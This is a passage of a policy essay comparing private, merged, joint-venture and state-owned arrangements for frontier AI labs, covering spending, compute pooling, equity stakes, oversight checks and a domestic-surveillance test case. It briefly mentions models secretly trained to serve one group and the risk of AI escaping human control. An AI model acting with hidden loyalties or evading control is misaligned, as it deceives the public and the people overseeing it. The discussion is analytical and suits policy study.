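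The events fit a gradual escalation less well. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, one of the government's milder powers, to make developers share safety-test results. Trump repealed that order, relied on voluntary testing, and then went almost directly to a measure that took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Because the government had given up its right to routine information, it had to rely on a warning from a company that both invested in one lab and competed with it. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers like Amazon may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, since they host the models and can see problems early. They would then be judging products that compete with their own.

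### What an equity stake would change

The state could also buy or receive shares. Under Trump, the government has invested directly in at least ten companies. It holds about 10% of Intel, whose share price had risen fourfold between the deal and June. Altman has proposed a public fund to hold shares in AI labs. The fund could pay money to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). The administration was reportedly in talks with OpenAI and several other labs, which would give up the shares voluntarily. Trump said the public would become "a partner".

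Bernie Sanders, who would make the transfer compulsory and take 50%, wants to spend the money on things like health care, education and housing. According to PYMNTS, Republicans would probably prefer tax cuts, so even politicians who agree on public ownership might disagree about how to use the proceeds.

At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, a 5% stake would be worth:

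5% × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion

If the government sold the shares and split the proceeds equally, each of roughly 340 million Americans would get a single payment of about $200. A 50% stake would be worth ten times as much.

A non-voting stake gives the government a share of the profits but doesn't change who holds the other four decision rights. If the government had owned a non-voting 5% of Anthropic in June, it would have lost money when Fable went offline, but it couldn't have ordered the withdrawal as a shareholder. The Commerce Department would still have needed its letter. Voting shares wouldn't have given it much more control, because the founders' company holds a majority of the general shareholder vote. A golden share could be tiny and still let the government stop a release, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to control.

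### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Kalash argues that the government should take small stakes in AI companies. Many people distrust these companies and worry about jobs, surveillance and concentrated wealth, while the companies benefit from government contracts, research grants and help with energy. He thinks the public should get something back, such as shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). The returns could pay for retraining, or for computing power that universities and small firms could use. The companies would gain too, since giving up 1–5% of their equity might cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

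Kalash mainly worries that the companies would gain lenient treatment by letting the government own a share of them. A government that owns part of a lab may hesitate to investigate it, enforce competition law against it or make it pay for harm its products cause. He argues that the state can't credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it strictly separates these roles.

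If a safety restriction cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake worth $70 billion would lose $7 billion, which could be enough to discourage the government from imposing it. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would also profit from delaying Anthropic's next model. Altman's proposal that every leading lab contribute 5% would mostly remove that incentive, but the government would still have a reason to regulate all of them leniently, and perhaps to make it harder for newcomers to compete.

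Kalash wants a separate public fund with few or no votes to hold the shares, and adds several safeguards:

- The ministries that regulate or buy AI have no part in running the fund.
- The fund has no board seats, or fills them with independent trustees who have a narrow financial mandate.
- Part-owned labs get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no special treatment in government purchasing.
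- The state gets no power to direct what a model says, and it gives no promise of a rescue if the company fails.

Where the government has put in public money, he thinks it should also negotiate for continued service to critical public users and for a third party to hold a copy of the safety documentation.

These rules would do a lot to stop officials from using shares to interfere with a lab, but less to remove the incentive to raise the share price. If voters received a yearly AI dividend, a president of either party would find it harder to approve a restriction that reduced it, even if the fund's managers were independent. Congress would also have to write the safeguards into law, because a later president could cancel any that rested on an executive order.

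The US government already has a conflict of interest as both a customer and a regulator of AI labs, even without owning shares in them. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough for early review. But the NSA reportedly uses Mythos itself, and it benefits from each week that nobody else has a powerful new model.

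## Which arrangement would develop AI fastest?

The present arrangement, in which private labs compete and investors pay, is probably the fastest, although a collapse in private funding could change that. A national project could go faster only by spending more, pooling the computing power of several labs, or managing the work better. Relative to the size of the economy, private companies already spend more on AI than the United States spent on the Moon landings. Pooling the leading labs' chips would save less than a year, and a slow reorganisation could easily use up that time.

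### Private money has overtaken the Manhattan Project

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) examined how to recognise when a crash programme might deliver AGI within a few years. They defined such a programme, very roughly, as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. They thought this would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", so only a few of the richest states could attempt it. Their yardstick was peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which they put at about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to $80 billion a year in 2020.

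That was a reasonable view at the time. No AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year, and training GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, had cost an estimated $12 million in computing. But in 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital investments (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*). Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of this pays for things like warehouses, but most of it goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

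The table compares these sums with the two government projects, scaled up to the present American economy. The scaled figures come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which puts Apollo at 0.8% of GDP, higher than Levin and Maas do. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover only computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's is its planned spending for 2026, and Anthropic's comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

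| Spending | Amount per year | Multiple of the Manhattan Project's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $122 billion | 1 |
| Apollo at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $244 billion | 2 |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 3.4 |
| Four technology companies, 2026 forecast | About $730 billion | 6 |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 0.4 |
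| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $40 billion | 0.3 |

No single lab's spending has reached the Manhattan Project's peak yet. But OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling, so both would pass that peak in 2027 if they kept growing at those rates.

A government could still outspend any one lab. Ten times OpenAI's budget would be $500 billion a year, about a third of what Congress approves annually for defence and most federal agencies. A hundred times would be $5 trillion, about a sixth of the US economy. A very determined government could therefore still reach the lower end of Levin and Maas's range, but four companies together are already investing more than that.

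Extra money might not speed up AI development much. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing capacity to meet demand. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

Labs can also now borrow tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion of this debt, which no supplier guaranteed, and 5.75% on a much larger portion, which the chip company Broadcom had promised to support and which would be repaid first. A federal guarantee could lower interest rates further, but it would do little to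 increase chip production unless the government also committed to buying chips in advance.

State money would matter much more if private investors became less willing to fund AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months. In a slump, a government could take over half-finished data centres and continue the work. Schneier and Sanders would also want it to buy the labs at that point.

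### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how large a model an American national project could train by the end of 2027. They imagined a project started by the government that pooled the private sector's computing resources and cost about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They weren't predicting or recommending such a project.

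They first assumed an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years. A fifth of it would go on things other than hardware, and each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year:

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $780 billion of chips at 2025 prices

Each of those dollars buys about 22 billion calculations per second. The project would use all the chips for a single training run of 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed. It would also store numbers less precisely, which doubles the speed:

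$780 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations

For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and assumed the project would get most of the AI chips in the United States. That would be equivalent to about 27 million H100s, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two estimates and is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

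The chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. Power companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct that capacity to the project.

That power estimate looks too low. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 29 gigawatts. Berg and Ho expect chips to become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but after two years of that the project would still need about 15 gigawatts, twice their figure. Electricity might therefore limit a single giant training run, though the project could spread the work over several sites.

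Berg and Ho acknowledge other problems. A war over Taiwan might start the project, but it would also cut off most of the chips. Labs normally scale up in stages, testing before each one, so a jump of several hundredfold might take longer than expected from the hardware alone.

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations according to Epoch AI. The national project's run would be 400 times larger. Labs no longer publish these figures, and the newest models are probably bigger. A speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷. If that is right, the national project's run would be about 150 times larger than theirs, and the industry would close that gap in a little over three years at its usual pace.

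Private companies bought the chips even though nobody started the national project. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), customers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the total to roughly triple again in 2026. If it does, and if the five largest American owners keep their share of about 70%, they will have some 42 million by the end of 2026, well above the 27 million in Berg and Ho's project and a year earlier. These chips belong to competing companies, so a government could still consolidate them, which Berg and Ho think would by itself move progress forward by about a year.

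### What pooling would gain

Suppose three labs have the same number of chips and combine them. The merged lab can train a model three times as large as each could before. But training runs grow quickly without any merger, by a factor of five a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The gain is therefore the time that each lab would have taken to triple its training runs alone:

ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about 8 months

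At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the gain would be nearly nine months. With a gain of eight months, the three labs would end up four months further behind than without the reorganisation if it stopped all useful work for a year. If they worked at half speed for that year, they would lose six months and come out two months ahead.

The real labs don't have equal computing power, so the leader gains less than a factor of three. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and compares each pool with OpenAI, which probably had the most computing power of any lab.

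| What the pool contains | H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 4.5 million | 2.6 | 7 months |
| The same three plus Meta's and SpaceX's labs | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 9 months |
| Everything the five largest American owners have | 14 million | 8 | 16 months |

A joint venture with the cloud providers has the most to gain in theory, but it could never use all 14 million chips for training, because they also run social media feeds, advertising and thousands of other companies' software. Even at OpenAI, about half the computing power in 2025 went to serving users. A state project could cut those users off, but it would lose their revenue and have to ask Congress to replace it.

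Pooling would help more if the industry slowed down. The leading labs have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI points out that they can't do this forever. If training runs grew only threefold a year, the equal labs in the example would gain a full year by pooling, but only once. After that, the merged lab would have no rivals' chips left to absorb, so it could grow no faster than chip manufacturers increased their output.

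AI companies already pool some computing power without merging. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. It also rented part of a second site, and the two together cost up to $15 billion a year.

### Management and lost rivalry

A larger training run doesn't always produce a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspect that xAI hadn't discovered the improvements in method other labs were using. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains, though GPT-5 probably required more in total once experiments are included.

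A lab's speed also depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiment to stop and how to fix a training run that has gone wrong. Competing labs make these decisions differently, and the labs that make them better pull ahead. A single project would have no rival to compare itself with, so nobody could tell whether its way of working was a good one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open whether the speed gained by pooling computing power would outweigh the ways centralisation slows development.

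Which arrangement would develop AI fastest depends partly on how much is left to discover. Levin and Maas call how easily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time its "surface area". The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which parts to work on. The Pentagon's research agency made a similar mistake with AI when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on machines with something like general intelligence, long before anyone knew how to build them.

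In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AGI was probably not yet ready for a crash programme, partly because rich technology companies weren't investing heavily in it. By that test it is ready now. However, labs still use much of their computing power to find out which methods work, so they clearly don't yet know every step needed to build AGI.

Economic history also suggests that coordination is better for pursuing a known approach than for finding a new one. An article published by the IMF (2025) argues that close coordination helped Japanese industry make incremental improvements but later slowed its move into software and the internet. In the United States, Silicon Valley's fiercely competitive firms outperformed the more hierarchical firms around Boston.

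Adam Thierer makes the broadest version of this argument in his essay for R Street. For much of the last century, American regulators controlled communications through licences, price limits, barriers to new entrants and government ownership of the airwaves. In his account, this created protected monopolies, stagnant markets and fewer new options for consumers. Regulators came to feel responsible for the health of existing companies. The economist Alfred Kahn found the same problem at the agency that controlled airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only solution was to abolish the agency. Thierer expects that a government that part-owned AI labs would choose winners in the same way, and that the labs would spend their energy on pleasing officials.

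He also gives a recent example of political goals displacing commercial ones. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An AI project would face similar political pressure, since senators would want data centres in their own states.

Most of Thierer's examples concern regulators who protected established private companies, rather than a government that pays for research and wants quick results. The internet began as the ARPANET, a government-funded network that sent its first message in 1969. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* adds that the telephone monopoly had to give others access to its network, and that this mattered a great deal once researchers began linking computers. State money can start a new technology. Thierer's evidence is stronger on the later stage, which frontier AI has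 already reached, when many firms are competing to improve a product.

A private monopoly might not be any better. Showalter and Edelson (2025) find in *Captured Innovation* that dominant technology companies keep inventing, but often hold back inventions that threaten their existing business, or release weaker versions. A voluntary merger of the labs could therefore produce better models but release them to the public later.

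### Where each arrangement loses time

*Defence contracting* slows AI development least, because a lab can keep training models while it negotiates. Anthropic kept releasing new commercial models throughout the Pentagon's 18-month vetting and their later dispute. The delay mainly affects the military, which gets the models later.

A *voluntary merger* would begin with an antitrust review and probably a lawsuit. The labs would have to operate separately until those ended, so the eight-month gain wouldn't start until then. They would then have to combine different software and chips. Google mostly uses its own chips, while Anthropic rents a mixture from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

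The partners in a *joint venture* would first have to agree on a charter. Congress created Comsat two years after AT&T announced its satellite plans. The Genesis Mission was quicker, but the Department of Energy took eight months to choose the first projects, even though it already owned the laboratories. Eight months is also how much time three equal labs would gain by pooling everything they have.

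*Government-owned laboratories* and *full nationalisation* would lose the most time because they would depend on annual appropriations. Replacing the four big companies' 2026 investment alone would take nearly half of all federal discretionary spending. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow.

Staff would also need security clearances, which normally go only to US citizens. If researchers had to wait 18 months for clearance, as Anthropic did to get its facilities cleared, the largest training runs elsewhere would grow about elevenfold over that period. Some of the best people would leave rather than wait, and rival labs could hire them immediately.

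An emergency could shorten many of these delays, as it did in 1942. Governments are also good at speeding up some things that now hold labs back. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Washington could reduce that with quicker permits, federal land and priority orders for turbines. But it can do all this for private companies, so this is more an argument for state support than for state ownership.

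### When slower is the point

People who want state control for the sake of safety may not mind if it slows development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, the stagnant monopoly Thierer describes becomes more attractive, and a year's delay would hardly count against Ackerman's plan to seize the labs.

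The same delay would defeat the purpose of a project meant to speed up AI development. A programme that moved more slowly than OpenAI would be of little use to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example. Aschenbrenner's plan in Situational Awareness requires the project to move quickly at first and show restraint later.

Accidental delay is also a poor substitute for a deliberate pause. A backlog of clearances would hold up safety researchers as much as anyone else, and a late budget could halt work while it was harmless, then arrive just as a dangerous model was ready to train. Chip factories would keep running during the delay. If a project trained nothing for a year while its stock of chips tripled, its next model could be three times as large as the one it postponed, and safety staff would have had no intermediate model to study.

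Labs could slow down in a more controlled way, without changing owners, by using more of their chips to serve users, as Thayer's 75% minimum would require. His Townhall column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), cites an estimate that the share is now below 40%. The minimum would cut the share left for research and training from over 60% to at most 25%, a factor of at least 2.4. At the current growth rate, that would set a lab back by about six and a half months, nearly as much as OpenAI would gain from a merger with DeepMind and Anthropic.

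## Which arrangement keeps those in charge accountable?

A slow project might still be worth having if the public could control the people running it. Aschenbrenner thinks only an elected government offers that control. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think a single project would remove some of the best checks on AI developers, and they doubt that written rules could replace those checks.

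### One chain of command or several rivals?

Aschenbrenner argues that the checks on governments have a better track record than those on AI labs. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes in Situational Awareness that the labs' special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. He adds that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by letting private companies have nuclear arsenals. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of a lab, whom only a few people can remove.

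Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI developer to work closely with the government. Their concern is what changes when there is only one developer.

With several labs, each has *rivals that can expose its misconduct*. They have the expertise to notice faults in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to point them out. Amazon's disputed warning about Fable 5 is a rough example. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to look neutral while it serves one person or group. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skills to discover this.

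*Public access* would probably shrink too. Competing labs sell their best models quickly and cheaply because customers can go elsewhere, but a monopoly could keep its best models for itself and the government. Hadshar and Davidson think losing access would affect much more than prices, because people without very powerful AI would have little influence compared with those who controlled it.

Finally, a single project would bring its leaders closer to the executive branch, because a president can't work closely with five labs at once but could with one. The project would gain the state's resources, and its leaders and the White House would become less able to restrain each other.

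Supporters of a single project can answer that Congress would write safeguards into the law creating it. The law could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require the project to publish its risk assessments, and ban it from lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would help but would be easier to undo than competition. A lab that mistreats its customers loses them to a rival, but a rule works only while someone enforces it. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it became enormously powerful.

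The same question applies to their own plan for several labs. If one lab pulled far ahead, they would make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. A lab far enough ahead might ignore those rules too, though its rivals would have a strong interest in reporting it.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but they are very unsure. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many safety researchers put it. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for an end to the race. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

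*America's Superintelligence Project*, which plans for a national project, acknowledges that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for that purpose, because the president alone can order a launch.

### A project limited to pre-training

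As a compromise, Davidson suggests a single project that does only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The project would then pass its models to at least six private companies, which would adapt the models to particular uses and compete to sell them.

Only the project could train ever larger models, so the race between Western labs to do so would end. But the project couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public, spend the profits on lobbying or design products that favoured its own leaders.

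The limits would be hard to enforce. The project would still have the weights, the data centres and people who knew how to adapt a model. It would also need to adapt some models itself, to test them for safety and to build AI agents for its own research. A president could therefore order a special version for government use, and outsiders might not notice. The companies would also depend on the project for every new model, so the government could punish a company by delaying its access. Davidson accepts that more work is needed to find out whether the limits would hold.

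### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 essay that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. His argument applies to companies as much as to governments. He expects that a lab which builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to speed up the lab's own research, so only a small group will know what it can do. If that group makes a mistake about safety, few outside researchers will be able to correct it. Even if it makes no mistake, it will decide what goals the AI has, and everyone else will find out later.

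Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a project has to keep its model weights secret to prevent theft. But it could protect its weights and training methods and still tell the public what its models can do and what rules they follow.

State control would probably make even this harder, since officials could classify the information and prosecute staff who revealed it. The White House already keeps secret its framework for reviewing private labs' models. Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm key officials. More people would then know the information, but the public would still have to trust those people.

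### The available checks

| Check | Private labs | Joint venture or merged lab | State-owned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Only for the officials who buy or regulate models | For public directors, if the charter requires it, as Comsat's did | For the project's leaders, if Congress requires it |
| Inspectors general | Government contracts | Government contracts and the state's role in the venture | The whole project |
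| Courts | The lab can sue the government | The venture can sue if its board agrees | Mostly outsiders, who must show that the project harmed them |
| Public records | Company filings, if the lab is listed on the stock market | Whatever the charter requires | Freedom of information requests, except for classified material |
| Shareholders | Yes, though founders may hold most of the votes | The partners | None |
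| Resignation | Staff can join a rival | Staff have fewer rivals to join | Staff can leave, but secrecy rules limit what they can say |
| Competitors | Several | Few or none | None, if it is the only project |

On paper, state ownership has the most formal oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse would add several institutions for a centralised AGI project, including a board of civilian experts nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board could be based on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where one party can hold at most three of the five seats. Its decisions would be binding, though, while the nuclear board can only make recommendations. The most consequential decisions, such as using a new AI model inside the project, would need a supermajority.

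A special inspector general with expertise in AI would check that the project followed its own safety rules. A separate team would work only on estimating risk, so that the people who wanted to train the next model wouldn't also judge how dangerous it was. Staff could object anonymously through a dissent channel, where a representative would speak for them, and the project would have to try to resolve the dispute.

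Staff who used that channel might not be safe from retaliation, because nobody has tested whether American whistleblower law covers dissent channels. Contractors who report safety risks must show "a substantial and specific danger", which is difficult when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

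The board has faced a larger problem since 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite a law that allowed it only for reasons such as neglect of duty. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), protection from dismissal may survive only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A board that can stop a government AI project almost certainly exercises executive power, so a president could probably fire any member who voted against a training run. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory board, but such a board couldn't stop a project. The Senate would have to confirm any replacement, which would give senators some leverage.

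Inspectors general are vulnerable too. President Trump has fired 17 of them, unlawfully, according to The UnPopulist's *Congress Must Assert Enforceable Powers to Check a Rogue Executive*. Several checks inside the executive branch are therefore weaker than they looked when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024.

### A test case: domestic surveillance

Suppose a defence official tells analysts to buy records of Americans' locations, web browsing and social media posts, and then to use a frontier model to list people likely to join protests against deportations.

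The Pentagon says law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but it doesn't count purchases of commercial data as surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of such bulk data. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme that spied on protesters used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

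A frontier model would make this work much easier. Older software matched records that shared a name or phone number, while a language model can sometimes identify people from their writing style and infer their politics from their posts. But it can also be confidently wrong. According to Just Security, a study found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20–60%. An analyst who fears missing a threat may not question the list.

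The official's lawyers might well approve the order. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to demand a week of someone's location history from a phone company, and in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that protection to much shorter periods. But the government says these rulings cover only data it forces companies to hand over, not data it buys. The official could also claim a foreign link. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the government doesn't treat foreign intelligence programmes as domestic surveillance, even though they collect vast numbers of Americans' messages. Targeting people for their political views would probably violate the First Amendment, but nobody could challenge it without first finding out about it.

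| Arrangement | Who could refuse | Who would know | Who could reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership with regulation | The lab, under its usage policy | The lab, if it monitors use | The government, Congress or a court; the lab can cut off access |
| Defence contracting | The lab, if its contract forbids this use | The agency; the lab, if it runs the model | The government, Congress or a court; the lab can end the contract |
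| Voluntary merger | The merged lab, unless it gave up that right in the deal | The agency; the lab, if it runs the model | The government, Congress or a court; the lab can end the contract |
| Joint venture | The board, if it has a vote on military uses | The agency; directors, if the charter entitles them to reports | The government, Congress or a court |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | Officials, or the contractor at the risk of losing its contract | Officials and cleared contractor staff | The government, Congress or a court |
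| Full nationalisation | Officials and staff, at the risk of their jobs | Officials and cleared staff | The government, Congress or a court |

Under *defence contracting*, whether the lab learns of the order depends largely on whose machines run the model. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of the order. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and that its cleared staff stay involved, so it might notice the order and could end the contract.

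OpenAI's contract forbids this use, but the original wording was less clear and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. ChatGPT users and OpenAI staff protested, and early reports indicated that people were uninstalling the app at nearly four times the usual rate, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Customers and employees had won better terms than the company had negotiated, and it is hard to see how customers could have put the same pressure on a government agency.

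The new wording still has gaps. It forbids only intentional surveillance, so an agency could argue that it was looking for foreign agents and came across Americans by accident. It also excludes the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies, which would need a separate agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the change but said people shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

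OpenAI's refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the surveillance, because the Pentagon has classified agreements with seven other companies. Competition makes misconduct easier to expose but each company's refusal less effective. A merged lab would be in a much stronger position to refuse, since the Pentagon would have no equally good supplier. But the government would also have only one board to persuade or threaten. If the government owned shares in the lab too, its officials would have a financial reason not to ask awkward questions.

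In a *joint venture* like the one sketched earlier, the government decides how the military uses its own copies of the models. The directors couldn't block an order to use those copies, and might not hear about it. Under *state ownership*, analysts and engineers could refuse an order or resign, but if the order was secret, they couldn't legally tell the public why. They could go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be little help, because it would judge only whether a model was technically safe and would have no say over how the government used it.

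Courts may also struggle to intervene. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't show that it would affect them. Someone on a secret list of protesters would face the same difficulty. A lab can more easily show that the government has harmed it, as Anthropic did in its lawsuits. Those lawsuits have had mixed results.

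Supporters of state control can reasonably object to how this test case is set up. If the order were lawful and urgently needed, perhaps to trace foreign saboteurs, a lab that refused it would be overruling an elected government. Voters couldn't dismiss the lab's executives, and competition might not help if every lab took the same view. State ownership also makes it clear whom to blame, whereas a government and its contractor can blame each other. But blame only helps if people learn of the order, and private ownership gives more people outside the government a chance to find out about it.

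### Federal charters as an alternative to ownership

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, would leave AI companies in private hands but require them to hold a federal charter, somewhat as national banks do. She published the framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October and has not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main terms:

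- Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years.
- A company could own AI models or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.
- Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- High-risk models would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
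- Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

Separating models from infrastructure would affect the cloud providers most. Google would presumably have to give up either DeepMind or its data centres. The framework also bans cross-shareholdings, so Microsoft and Amazon might have to sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon could then no longer be a lab's investor, supplier and competitor at once, as it was when it warned officials about Fable 5. But labs would lose their richest backers and might have to abandon their own data-centre projects. The framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the separation would work, so its reach is unclear.

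Charters could make a real difference in the surveillance case. The framework would bar some uses of location, shopping and health data. If that rule covered government work, a lab could refuse an order on the ground that it was unlawful, and no other chartered lab could lawfully take the work instead. The public-interest director might also hear about the order, whereas a defence contract doesn't guarantee that any outsider will.

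But the charter system would give the government new ways to pressure companies. Congress would presumably approve each large company's charter by law, so a president could veto the charter of a company that had offended the White House. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably also fire the head of the charter authority at will. A government that could close a lab by refusing to renew its charter would have much of the power of ownership without buying the company.

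### What the new Congress could do

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027.

Private ownership makes this power more useful. Legal 500's *Democrats Win Big* (2026) predicts that investigators will go straight to companies for information, because companies have fewer defences than the executive branch and usually cooperate more. Jim Himes, who is likely to lead the House Intelligence Committee, has already asked a defence industry association to remind its members that they must answer Congress, according to National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami*. A committee could ask OpenAI what its safety software had recorded about the Pentagon's use of its models. If the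 government owned OpenAI, those records would belong to the executive branch, and the administration could resist handing them over for months or years. However, a state-owned lab would need money from Congress every year, which would give Congress a much stronger hold over it than over a privately funded company.

Some of this scrutiny has begun. In November, Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, asking how they handle data. The recipients, listed in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), include Palantir and Clearview AI but no frontier lab. Adam Smith, who is expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to bring back its investigations subcommittee. National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in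 2027* also reports that the Senate's homeland security committee is hiring an adviser on AI security and safety.

The party has not decided who would lead the work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction.

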